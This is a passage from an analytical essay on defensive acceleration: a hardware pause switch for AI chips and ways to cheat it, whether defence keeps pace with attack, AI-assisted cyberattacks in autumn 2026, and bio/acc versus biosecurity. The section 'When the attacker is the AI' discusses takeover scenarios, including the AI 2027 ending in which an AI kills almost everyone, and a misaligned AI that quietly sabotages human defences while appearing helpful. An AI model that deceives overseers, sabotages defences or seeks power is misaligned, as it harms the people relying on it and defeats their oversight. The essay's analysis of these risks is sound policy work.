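Requiring all three signatures makes both justified and unjustified pauses more likely. Suppose the three bodies act independently, and each has a 5 percent chance in a given year of refusing for a bad reason, such as a political quarrel. The chance that at least one refuses and causes a pause is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. If two signatures were enough, the chance of an unjustified pause would be about 0.7 percent. But suppose each body has a 50 percent chance of recognising a real emergency in time. Buterin's rule then leads to a pause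 with a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent, compared with 50 percent under the two-signature rule. His choice makes sense if missing a catastrophe is far worse than stopping the world's AI by mistake.

Neither rule prevents a body from threatening to withhold its signature until it gets what it wants. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, a report that the British agency ARIA commissioned, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider similar problems for chips that enforce rules agreed between countries. They treat unanimous approval of new rules as a protection against abuse and consider supermajorities as an alternative. They also propose a basic set of rules that would act as a fallback and a bill of rights, whereas the only fallback for Buterin's chips is to stop.

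A global switch is not decentralised, and anyone who shares Verdon's fear of an alliance between governments and technology companies has reason to dislike it. Its best defence is that the bodies controlling it could stop only everyone or no one. They could not favour anyone, read people's data or decide what people build. They would still hold some power, though much less than critics of central control usually have in mind, and Buterin accepted this only because he was asking what to do in the worst case.

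Buterin thought the alternatives were worse. Governments usually discuss hardware controls as export controls, which he summarised as "we trust our side, but not the other side". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted America to race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept limits on its machines. Buterin feared that this would combine the dangers of a race with those of central control, and preferred to limit everyone equally. He was still arguing against racing for a lead in November 2026, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026). In April 2026, by contrast, American lawmakers were considering the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop people diverting American chips to adversaries, above all China, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

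### Cheating

The proposal drew few direct replies, and apparently no detailed one from e/acc's leaders. Coinlive reported that an unnamed critic of d/acc thought it naive to expect a 90 to 99 percent cut in computing power without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but considered it less difficult than other pauses. He argued that governments would make the crucial decision before the dangerous period began, and that a country that wanted to defect would then need months of preparation to manufacture new hardware, whereas under a purely legal pause it could defect secretly and with little effort.

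This argument is good if a government suddenly changes its mind, but weaker if the government plans ahead, because a few months' delay is short compared with a two-year pause, and a country could start making unlocked chips before the pause began.

Aarne and Petrie write that an attacker could also corrupt the manufacturing process, divert chips to a secret data centre and tamper with them there, or tamper with them quietly in a known one. Countries would also worry that whoever designed the lock had left a backdoor. People have long speculated that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and a flaw in a physical seal might be harder to spot than one in mathematics.

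To address mistrust, Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries design the lock together and justify each choice, or that two rival blocs each make a security processor. Both processors would check everything, and the device would lock itself if their outputs differed, so a country would be safe unless the two blocs conspired. The report also calls for oversight of factories, a register of chips and data centres, and help from intelligence agencies in looking for violations. Aarne and Petrie think that consumer graphics chips could probably be exempt, as Buterin wanted, and that small amounts of unregistered computing power would not defeat the system.

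Smuggling would be less of a problem for a hardware pause than it is for export controls, because a lock built into a chip stays in it when the chip is smuggled across a border. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

No single country could achieve the whole cut in computing power by shutting down its own machines. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. If both countries shut down all of theirs, about 18 percent would still be running elsewhere. Locks installed at the factory would also cover those machines, so the consent of chipmaking countries matters most. Researchers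 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) similarly argue that halting the development of superintelligence does not require every country's participation if a coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

Armies remain the hardest case for a hardware pause. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concludes that countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but it predicts severe political obstacles to detailed checks on AI in weapons. Buterin's lock makes it hard to exempt a military user once the chips exist, but a government could still order unlocked chips for its army.

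### Time for what

Buterin returned to the idea in December 2025, when the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* reports that he wanted people to build a pause button for a later emergency instead of slowing AI down immediately. That plan depends on recognising the emergency, and in 2024 he had told Wiblin that he was not sure a clear warning would come. Because the signatures are weekly, machines could also keep running for up to seven days after a body decided to stop them.

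Other people who want a pause think one or two years would be far too short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, would hold back superintelligence until people could develop it safely, however long that took. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international deal. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

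Buterin described liability and the hardware switch as "only temporary stopgaps". He reasoned that whatever a supercomputer can do today, a laptop will probably be able to do in five years. Exempting consumer hardware made the switch more tolerable, but it also meant the switch would eventually stop working. He wanted to use the time before then to strengthen defences against the main ways an AI might take over the world. It might hack computers, create a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another, and d/acc already had a category of defence for each. Liability would give the owners of computers and laboratories a reason to install those defences before anyone needed the switch.

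## Whether defence can keep pace with attack, 2025–2026

Buterin wanted liability rules and a hardware pause to allow time for building defences. The delay is useful only if those defences can keep up with attacks. D/acc's premise is that they can, if people choose carefully what to build. Several researchers examined this premise in 2024 and 2025, and a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026 tested part of it.

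In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He expected any official division between them to dissolve within a decade. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, replies that even a few years of separation could be valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

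### The defenders' head start

Clancy, an economist then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, also gives a reason for optimism that does not depend on telling the dangerous from the harmless. Most people do not want to hurt others, so groups planning mass murder tend to be small, and new technology is usually too expensive and difficult for small groups. At its peak, the American atomic bomb project employed about one in every thousand of the country's workers, and no terrorist group has ever built a nuclear weapon. People working on defence can also recruit openly, raise money and ask experts around the world to find their mistakes.

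He turns this into a simple model. The world's stock of technological capabilities grows at a rate g each year. Large organisations can use a new capability at once, and small groups can use it T years later. A share s of capabilities is safe and a share o is offensive. If only small groups attack, then

safe capabilities / offensive capabilities = (s / o) × (1 + g)ᵀ.

Suppose the two shares are equal, growth is 3 percent a year and the lag is 20 years. The ratio is 1.03²⁰, or about 1.81, so defenders have 181 safe capabilities for every 100 offensive ones that attackers can use. If growth rises to 4 percent, the ratio rises to 2.19, because defenders' 20-year head start then includes more progress. This result supports e/acc at least as much as d/acc, because it is a reason to speed up science in general.

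AI could shrink the head start by giving small groups skills that used to require a large staff. Suppose it lets them use a fraction x of the capabilities that only large organisations would otherwise have. With equal shares, the ratio becomes

1 / (x + (1 − x) / (1 + g)ᵀ).

If x is one half, the ratio falls from 1.81 to 1.29. (Clancy's simplified formula has a 1 where it should have an x, but his conclusion that faster science helps defenders still holds.) The ratio could never reach 2, however fast science became, because attackers would always have more than half as many capabilities as defenders.

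Clancy also assumes that the lag stays the same when science speeds up. If growth doubled to 6 percent, the lag would have to stay above about ten years to keep the original ratio of 1.81. An AI that taught amateurs to do expert work might shorten the lag to less than that.

More seriously, the model counts capabilities without weighing their importance. One weapon that nobody can stop matters more than 81 spare inventions, and a safe invention, such as a better battery, may not protect anybody from a hacker. The model also leaves out attacks by governments, although Buterin thought militaries were the most likely source of a superintelligence catastrophe. A large state has no lag to overcome, so the ratio in the example would be 1 against such an attacker. In the model, large organisations adopt new technology as soon as it exists, but real ones can leave a known weakness in place for years.

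Speed might also help by shortening the period of danger. In a 2020 paper that Clancy discusses, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that economic growth may increase the danger each year but also make a society rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner. Suppose a dangerous period would last 50 years, with a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, for a total risk of about 4.9 percent. If faster growth shortened the period to 25 years but raised the annual risk to 0.15 percent, the total would fall to about 3.7 percent. The benefit disappears if the annual risk doubles to 0.2 percent, or if the richer society doesn't spend the money on safety.

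Clancy would rather pursue faster science and lower risk through separate policies, much as a government might cut taxes to encourage growth and subsidise renewable energy to limit climate change. Most inventors could then ignore the question d/acc supporters want them to ask, which is whether their work helps defence more than attack.

### Why attack may be easier

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is much less hopeful that defence can keep pace, arguing that AI often favours the attacker in biology and in attacks on infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt had advised Clifford on the def/acc programme.

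Their argument about infrastructure concerns patch lag, the time that software stays unrepaired after somebody finds a flaw in it. Browsers such as Chrome update frequently, so their flaws are fixed quickly. The software that runs a water plant may go unrepaired for years or even decades, because the plant has to run without interruption, other equipment works only with the old version, or the company that wrote the software has gone out of business. The defender has to deal with every flaw, since an attacker needs to find only one.

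When attackers get faster, who suffers depends on how long each defender takes to install patches. Suppose attackers used to need 60 days to exploit a newly published flaw, and AI cuts this to five. Software that updates within three days is safe in both cases. A water plant that takes a year to patch used to be exposed for 305 days and is now exposed for 360. A company that takes 30 days used to be safe and is now exposed for 25, even though it patches as quickly as before.

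Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of digital thermostats. An attacker who controlled enough of them could switch them on and off every few minutes, and the power surges could burn out transformers that take years to replace. The same danger applies to the village solar panels that Buterin recommends. If thousands of homes use the same internet-connected controller, an attacker could use a single flaw to shut down all their panels instead of having to disable them one at a time.

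Hendrycks and colleagues propose a remedy similar to d/acc. They would spread a dual-use technology widely if it favours defence, and restrict it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. But they put AI systems that can engineer weapons of mass destruction firmly in the restricted group, so they want governments to track AI chips and protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft.

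*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of MIRI, criticises defensive acceleration directly. It considers a future in which governments regulate AI lightly, powerful models reach many people, including terrorists, and society relies on defensive technology for safety. Barnett and Scher argue that defence would then have to succeed in every relevant field. Threats of retaliation could not make up for gaps, because they do not deter suicide terrorists. They expect some weapons, such as biological ones, to remain much easier to use than to stop.

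They concede that the approach might avoid some risks. How much a partial defence helps depends on whether the threat is accidental or deliberate. Suppose there are five routes to catastrophe, each with an independent 2 percent chance of leading to one. The total risk is about 9.6 percent. If the catastrophes would be accidents, closing three routes is a large improvement, because it reduces the risk to about 4 percent. But a determined attacker who finds three routes closed will try the other two, so the risk from such attackers may hardly fall until defenders close the last easy route.

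Barnett and Scher also pair d/acc with light regulation, which was no longer Buterin's whole position by January 2025. They suggest that strict controls on the supply chains for dangerous technology would make d/acc more viable, though these would need much more government involvement. They ask whether AI systems could watch for threats and then have their memories wiped, to limit what anyone could learn about the people under surveillance. Buterin would have to decide whether this still amounts to a surveillance network. It would collect less than an ordinary one, but whoever controlled it could stop wiping the memories.

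### Letting defenders go first

Another way to help defenders is to give them powerful AI before attackers can get it, an approach known as differential access. A company whose new model finds complicated flaws in code might first offer it to security researchers and the maintainers of widely used open-source software, who would repair the flaws it found before the company released it more broadly. In Clancy's terms, this would deliberately lengthen the lag T.

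A company would limit access according to what the model can do and how safely each defender could use it. It could promote a weaker model to everyone, offer a stronger one to vetted researchers while monitoring what they do, and reserve the strongest for a few organisations. At the extreme, a government could keep a model to itself and use it to run simulated attacks on other organisations' systems, so that those organisations learn where they are weak without using the model themselves.

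This last arrangement helps schools and small hospitals, which are among the easiest targets but often lack the staff to use a dangerous tool or keep it secure. They would benefit more if their software supplier had access and passed on the repairs. The defenders' head start is temporary, because open-weight models follow the leading ones and foreign intelligence services may steal a model or build their own.

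Differential access favours defence, but somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, and that would usually be the company that built the model or a government. Either could favour its friends and turn away a competitor or a critic. Supporters of def/acc might accept this risk for the sake of security. Giving one organisation that power is harder to reconcile with d/acc, since Buterin prefers protections that do not rely on a large central body. A delay of a few weeks while maintainers repair their software would be a small concession, but permanent restrictions would leave a few organisations far ahead of everybody else.

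### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Cyber security is the best available test of these arguments, because both attackers and defenders already use AI. In a July 2025 essay, Buterin predicted that the "endgame" strongly favours defence once developers can check their code with superintelligent bug finders, even if attackers who get such tools first do well for a time. Kokotajlo (2025) reprinted the essay with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

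Buterin expected some flaws to survive because programmers may fail to describe what they want, and companies will probably use better tools to write more software instead of making unimportant programs safer. He thought neither problem should apply to systems that keep people alive. His evidence included a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, from a survey he had an AI research tool compile. The survey covered software written with the best security techniques, so it is weak evidence about the software at a neglected water plant.

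In autumn 2026, software repairs and cyberattacks both increased. On 3 November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws, but Horne warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers could now find weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for far too long.

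Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), Martin explains that the attackers were using frameworks that let AI agents do much of the work. Developers had designed these frameworks for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weak points. Attackers combined them with cheap open models, or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. They reportedly used one framework, Artex, in a breach at the European Commission.

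These details are awkward for d/acc. Red-teaming software is meant for defence and open models spread power, so a developer applying Buterin's criteria could reasonably have approved of both, but together they made attacks faster and cheaper.

However, in its warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited and said the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. In its view, good security practice stops nearly all of the attacks it has seen. If so, effective defences already existed, but the victims had not put them in place. The agency can judge only the attacks it knows about, though, and it is most likely to miss the cleverest.

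Unoriginal attacks still matter when they take little effort to launch. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a month and 1 percent succeed, they cause 100 breaches. If AI raises attempts to 100,000 a month, defenders have to cut the success rate to 0.1 percent to keep breaches at 100.

NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving many organisations exposed, and warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* tells organisations to expect a wave of patches for flaws that have built up over decades. Each patch protects those who install it, but it can also show attackers what was wrong with the old version. By finding many flaws for defenders to fix, AI may therefore increase the danger to anyone who cannot install all the patches.

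NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* adds that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that a criminal can let an agent try a thousand things and ignore the 999 that fail, while a hospital cannot risk an agent's mistakes on the computers that run its wards.

The best evidence for Buterin's prediction is that AI can now permanently remove some kinds of software flaw. By late 2026, it had begun writing proofs for existing software libraries. Where a proof rules out a type of error, even a more powerful AI cannot find one to exploit, so defenders no longer have to keep pace with attackers on that type of error.

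Formal verification guarantees only the specific properties that are proved. A proof that a library can never crash with a memory error would not stop attackers who use stolen passwords or badly configured servers. A hospital benefits from a verified library only after it replaces its existing version. Buterin may well be right about software that people write carefully and update often, but the autumn's attacks exploited old weaknesses. His endgame could take decades to reach the systems where Hendrycks and colleagues expect the worst damage.

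It is also unclear how long good practice will be enough. In December 2026, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in frontier models was changing the risks for all organisations. If cheap models later gain the same abilities, attackers may no longer need to rely on old weaknesses.

### When the attacker is the AI

The attacks of autumn 2026 were cases of misuse, in which people used AI to cause harm. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Loss of control is a different danger, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI. Secure software might help against both, but the balance of resources between attacker and defender would be very different. Terrorists usually have less money and worse technology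 than the societies they attack. A superintelligence with its own goals might have better technology than anyone, and people might be relying on it to build their defences.

People could lose control of AI without any attack. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how companies and armies could hand decisions to AI a few at a time, each time for a sensible reason, until they can't take them back. Better defences would not prevent this, because nobody would be attacking. Attack and loss of control can also overlap, since a person might deliberately release a powerful AI with instructions to survive and spread.

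The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, is mainly about loss of control. In its worse ending, America races China to build superintelligence, and the leading company wrongly believes that its AI shares human goals. In mid-2030 an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

Buterin's July 2025 essay objected to this scenario's assumption that the leading AI acquires godlike powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they were, even though the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI could turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest could install sensors and air filters in buildings. He expected slower progress than the scenario describes, but he did not argue about the dates or about whether superintelligence is dangerous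 by default.

Buterin wanted any attack to have a high chance of at least partly failing, which might deter an AI that already held a powerful position. He did not claim that people would win such a war outright. Even this limited aim depended on local security forces that Consensus-1 did not control and on computers that it could not hack all at once. People would also have to want to defend themselves, and a superintelligence might persuade them not to. Buterin proposed giving them slightly weaker AIs of their own to analyse what the stronger one told them. If time was short, he thought it might be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and programmers in important positions.

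Kokotajlo doubted that the second-strongest AI would be on the human side. He expected the leading companies to merge with their competitors or drive them out, and thought any rival AI might be misaligned too. People would then be asking a misaligned AI to build their defences against it. He predicted that this AI would fund impressive d/acc projects but neglect the ones that could stop it, and that too few people would recognise the neglect as sabotage.

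Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, suggested having human experts independently list the 50 most promising defences and compare their list with the AI's. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, this would be some evidence that it was holding back. The check requires few resources, but it can only reveal missing ideas that human experts can think of, and the company's leaders would have to be worried enough to run it. Davidson thought the company was unlikely to make the effort.

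Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how big a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo feared that trustworthy AIs six months behind a hostile one would lose. He would have been more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader. Davidson thought six months would matter little, because building physical infrastructure takes years. Their disagreement is partly about the speed of progress. A six-month lead would make the leader twice as capable if AI's abilities doubled every six months, but 64 times as capable if they doubled every month.

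Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous, and that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if defence is possible. He also shared Buterin's preference for protecting potential victims over hunting down attackers, but thought that hunting down attackers is sometimes the only option. He pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they cannot give everyone body armour.

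Kokotajlo thought the best strategy for superintelligence was to make sure that the most powerful AIs at any time were trustworthy, and he wanted countries to govern their development together. Buterin conceded that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. He therefore continued to support alignment research and slower progress towards superintelligence, and suggested a treaty on the most advanced hardware as the least intrusive way to slow it.

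## Biotechnology accelerationism (bio/acc) and biosecurity

Biology is one of the fields where Hendrycks and colleagues think AI often favours the attacker. Supporters of bio/acc want people to develop biotechnology faster and with fewer barriers, because patients die while they wait for treatments. People who work on biosecurity, which aims to prevent accidental and deliberate outbreaks, mostly want those treatments too, but they worry that some of the tools that speed up medicine could also help someone start an epidemic.

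### A beach club and a token

The earliest known use of the label with a firm date is *The bio/acc Summit* (2024), a one-day event on 7 July 2024, though people may have used the tag on Twitter earlier. Vitalia, a longevity community, held it at a beach club on the Honduran island of Roatán as part of a month-long programme called "Accelerate & Live Forever". *The bio/acc Summit* invites "renegade scientists, crypto-futurists and lifespan bioengineers", and its subtitle recommends pursuing longevity through "network states", Srinivasan's term for online communities that acquire land and seek recognition as countries.

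Vitalia made its location part of its argument by meeting in Próspera, a charter city with its own regulations, which promoters advertise to biotechnology companies as "flexible". *In a Honduran city, biotechs create gene therapy cocktails to fight aging* (Fattorini, 2025) describes two companies that set up there. Minicircle opened a clinical site in 2021 for an early trial that also has a site in Texas. Unlimited Bio incorporated in the city in 2024, and its chief executive credits the lax rules with helping it pursue its ambitious goals.

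Eleven days after the summit, BIO Protocol, which uses cryptocurrency to fund biotechnology, asked its token holders to approve a "bio/acc incentives program". Holders voted about 108 million tokens in favour and none against. BIO set aside 132.8 million tokens, 4 percent of its supply, mainly for bioDAOs, online groups that pool money for biological research and vote on decisions with tokens.

The programme offered far more for financial success than for medical evidence. A group would earn 5 million tokens for running a clinical trial with at least 1,000 people on three continents, and 10 million if more than $25 million of its own token traded in a single day. It would earn 125 million if it launched a token tied to a project's intellectual property and that token's market value stayed above $250 million for a month. BIO reasoned that intellectual property on a blockchain is a fundamental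 source of value for these groups. The three-member committee in charge could change the amounts, and any two members could approve a payment.

BIO also had too few tokens left to pay even one of the largest rewards in full. It had 108.8 million after giving out 24 million for milestones that groups had already reached, including 21 million to VitaDAO, which funds research into ageing.

Individuals could earn 100,000 tokens for using experimental products such as cybernetic implants or follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. That was 20 times the 5,000 they could earn for helping to find out whether such products worked, by contributing to a clinical trial or reporting their own results. BIO later proposed closing the first season and designing new rewards, saying it wanted them to match changed market conditions.

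No bio/acc text has the standing of Buterin's essays. BIO reportedly invited people to sign a bio/acc manifesto, but no copy has been found. Two writers have written short arguments for bio/acc, and neither speaks for the summit or the token holders.

There is also little sign that the founders of synthetic biology companies adopted the bio/acc label. Many people who want faster biotechnology do without it, including the industry's American trade body, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), which is separate from BIO Protocol and much more influential than Vitalia. In November 2026 it released a seven-part plan, *BioAdvance: Securing America's Biotech Future*, which Bergeson (2026) summarises in *BIO Releases Plan to Strengthen U.S. Biotechnology Leadership*. The plan aims to speed up American drug development and counter China's rapid rise, according to Wu (2026) in *BIO unveils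 plan for US to remain biotech's 'global leader'*.

### The cost of slow medicine

The main moral argument for bio/acc is one Buterin made about bioethics in 2023, that people notice deaths in a failed experiment but overlook the far larger number caused by delay. Pala, in *[bio/acc]*, argues that "slow science" was never safe, because diseases spread while patients waited for treatments that never came. He blames institutional inertia rather than a lack of ideas, a view he says he kept hearing from scientists, founders and investors. His main example is the Covid vaccine, which took less than 12 months. Vaccines had typically taken five to ten years, and people had considered the Ebola vaccine Ervebo fast at five.

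Covid shows that companies and regulators can move much faster when they want to, but not that the whole process can take a year. Researchers had been working on mRNA vaccines since the early 1990s, and governments paid for large trials and factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which they don't do for an ordinary disease.

Delaying an effective treatment does harm, but the harm is easy to overestimate. If a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, two unnecessary years of review would result in 20,000 preventable deaths. But most drugs that enter human trials never win approval, often because they don't work or aren't safe. Counting only the successful drugs overstates the harm because it treats all the time spent on trials as wasted, when the trials were needed to find out which drugs worked.

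The argument about cost is harder to answer. A company will not spend $100 million testing a drug it expects to bring in $50 million, even if the drug would work. Patients never learn of a treatment that nobody tested, so they do not complain about missing it. Cheaper trials would make more of these drugs worth developing without lowering the standard of evidence. Próspera mainly relaxes the rules, which may save money but can leave doctors elsewhere unconvinced by the results.

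Political commentator Richard Hanania argues for "bioaccelerationism" in reproductive technology, where he wants progress "as fast and with as few guardrails as possible". His example is Fertilo, a method of maturing eggs outside the body, which reduces the hormone injections for in vitro fertilisation (IVF) from 10–14 days to three. In *Bioaccelerationism Is a No Brainer*, he gives three reasons to worry less about such techniques than about AI. First, they spread slowly, which leaves time to notice mistakes. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and IVF still accounts for only about 2 percent of births. Second, the families who choose a technique bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. Third, parents want healthy and intelligent children, who also benefit everyone else.

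These are good reasons for treating IVF differently from AI, though a mistake often harms a child who had no say. They don't justify relaxing about infectious disease, because a virus can spread without being affordable or socially acceptable, and most of the people it harms had nothing to do with the decision to study it. Hanania briefly extends the argument about slow adoption to "any other kind of biotechnology we might develop", and readers objected at once. One pointed out that a laboratory leak, if it caused Covid, would be a case of biotechnology reaching everyone on earth very quickly. A reply under the essay then limited the claim to reproductive technology and conceded that "other things can be more complicated".

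Another of Hanania's readers feared a revolt if 80 percent of Americans could not afford to raise their children's intelligence while the rest could. Others replied that technologies that start as luxuries usually become cheap. This disagreement about inequality has little to do with biosecurity, but it shows how much the word "biotechnology" covers, since someone can want easier IVF and fear engineered children without having an opinion about viruses.

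### Why biosecurity researchers object

In an episode on AI and biological risk, Wiblin interviewed a guest who thinks people can engineer pathogens far worse than those nature has produced. Natural viruses evolve to spread, and killing people does not necessarily help them do so, but a person who wanted to cause harm would not be limited in this way. The guest expects AI to let a wider range of people attempt such an attack as AI agents take over more of the steps, and to help even state weapons programmes do more damage.

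Defence in biology also starts late. Covid spread around the world within about three months, while the fastest vaccine in history took most of a year. Unlike attackers, defenders have to show that a treatment is safe for millions of healthy people, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. Faster approval would narrow the gap, which is one reason many people in biosecurity agree with bio/acc about regulators.

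Suppose faster approval saves 50,000 lives a year. If the same reforms also raised the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people by a quarter of a percentage point, they would cause an average of 50,000 deaths a year, cancelling the benefit. But approving a cancer drug sooner does not make a pandemic more likely. The danger comes from a much smaller set of tools and experiments, so a government can speed up most of medicine without increasing that risk. Bio/acc's supporters weaken their case when they treat every restriction as inertia.

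### Three places to check

Most scientists who need custom DNA order it from a company, which can check the order. Slides by the manufacturer Twist Bioscience describe checking the customer and comparing the requested sequence with known sequences. More than 40 companies belong to an industry group that develops common practices. Members can hold each other to a standard but cannot make other companies follow it, so biosecurity advocates generally want governments to make screening compulsory.

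The burden of screening falls on honest customers. If a system wrongly flags 1 percent of a million harmless orders, somebody has to follow up 10,000 false alarms, perhaps to find a handful of orders that matter. A small laboratory may wait weeks for its order to clear, and a company that screens carefully can lose business to one that doesn't. Better software would reduce both the delays and the risk, so funding it should appeal to both accelerationists and biosecurity advocates.

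AI has made screening harder because design tools can produce proteins that look less like natural ones. Microsoft identified a potential weakness and privately reported it to the industry group. It then worked with member companies and four makers of screening tools, following the procedure that security researchers use for software flaws. This gave defenders time to respond before the problem became public, a small example of the head start that supporters of differential access recommend. That head start depended on Microsoft temporarily keeping the problem secret.

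Research on dangerous pathogens is harder to supervise. Universities and funders can review an experiment before it begins, require a more secure laboratory or refuse to pay. Supporters of such research say that it helps people prepare for natural outbreaks, while critics say that an accident could cause the outbreak it was meant to prevent. In May 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to suspend federal funding for what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research, at least until they had a new policy. The order shows that an administration hostile to regulation in general can still be strict about this kind of work. Review can also miss dangers. The Australians who made the lethal strain of mousepox were looking for a contraceptive, so a committee that asked only about their purpose would have seen nothing wrong.

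AI developers can also restrict their models by training them to refuse dangerous requests, keeping some data out of training, or offering the strongest abilities only to vetted researchers. Wiblin's guest thinks access controls are useful but not enough alone. He says guardrails are better than ever but probably won't hold in the long run. He considers defensive acceleration the most robust and least explored response.

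In 2024, more than 150 biologists in Asia, Europe and North America voluntarily made ten commitments about using AI to design proteins, including a promise to avoid research likely to enable harm (*Toward Managing AI Bio Risk*). The statement came out of a meeting at David Baker's Institute for Protein Design in Seattle. Baker, who shared a Nobel Prize later that year for designing proteins, said that AI would produce new vaccines, medicines and materials, and that scientists also had to minimise the chance of anyone misusing their tools (GeekWire, 2024). The commitments show that leading scientists see no contradiction between speed and care, though they have no force over anyone who did not sign them.

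### What AI can do in biology so far

The best experiment on whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory found that it made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without AI models from mid-2025. Earlier worries had rested largely on written tests, which measure what a model knows. The trial measured whether people could do the practical work, which also requires manual skill and the ability to recognize what has gone wrong.

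A trial of this size can miss a moderate effect. If 8 people had finished without AI and 15 with it, in groups of about equal size, the success rate would have almost doubled, but the difference would still not have been significant on the usual statistical test. The models were also more than a year old by the end of 2026, after a period of rapid progress. The participants were novices, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI could help a trained scientist or a government programme.

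AI companies rely on their own tests to judge that more serious danger. Anthropic has two thresholds, one for chemical and biological weapons that already exist and a higher one for new kinds. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) says the company already treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

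A company can treat a model as over the lower threshold without contradicting the trial, because it has to act before an attack provides conclusive evidence. But the company also writes the thresholds, runs the tests and loses money if it holds a model back. People who distrust AI companies and people who distrust regulation could both object to this arrangement.

AI has also become much better at designing molecules that might become medicines. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, OpenAI reported on 24 November 2026 that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task usually done by specialised biology models. Specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding across five targets, and about 11 percent of the designs bound, according to UA.News. This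 skill is useful for defenders because many drugs and diagnostic tests work by attaching to a target.

At that rate, a laboratory that tested 20 independent designs would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that binds (1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90). Turning that protein into a medicine would still require finding out whether it works in the body, whether it is safe and how to manufacture it. AI is speeding up design, which was already the quickest part of the process, while bio/acc's supporters complain about the slow steps that follow. Because those steps remain slow, better design alone does not remove the defender's disadvantage in an outbreak.

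The result also makes oversight harder. In 2024, biologists could hope to make protein design safer by agreeing on rules for their own specialised models, but a general-purpose model made by a company can now do some of the same work.

### Open medicine and open tools

Bio/acc and d/acc overlap considerably. Supporters of both want vaccines sooner and cheap tests that people can use without going through a hospital. They distrust large institutions and use cryptocurrency to pay for research that ordinary funders neglect, and many hope to live much longer. Buterin shares bio/acc supporters' impatience with medical regulators and invited longevity researchers to Zuzalu the year before Vitalia's summit.

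Buterin and BIO agree less about open science than their language suggests. Buterin wants vaccines that anyone can inspect and make. BIO's programme was meant to increase the amount and value of intellectual property, and a group earns more from intellectual property if it controls who can use it. Anyone may buy the tokens, but this does not make the research free to copy. Buterin's Balvi fund gives money away, so it can support a method of cleaning air that nobody owns.

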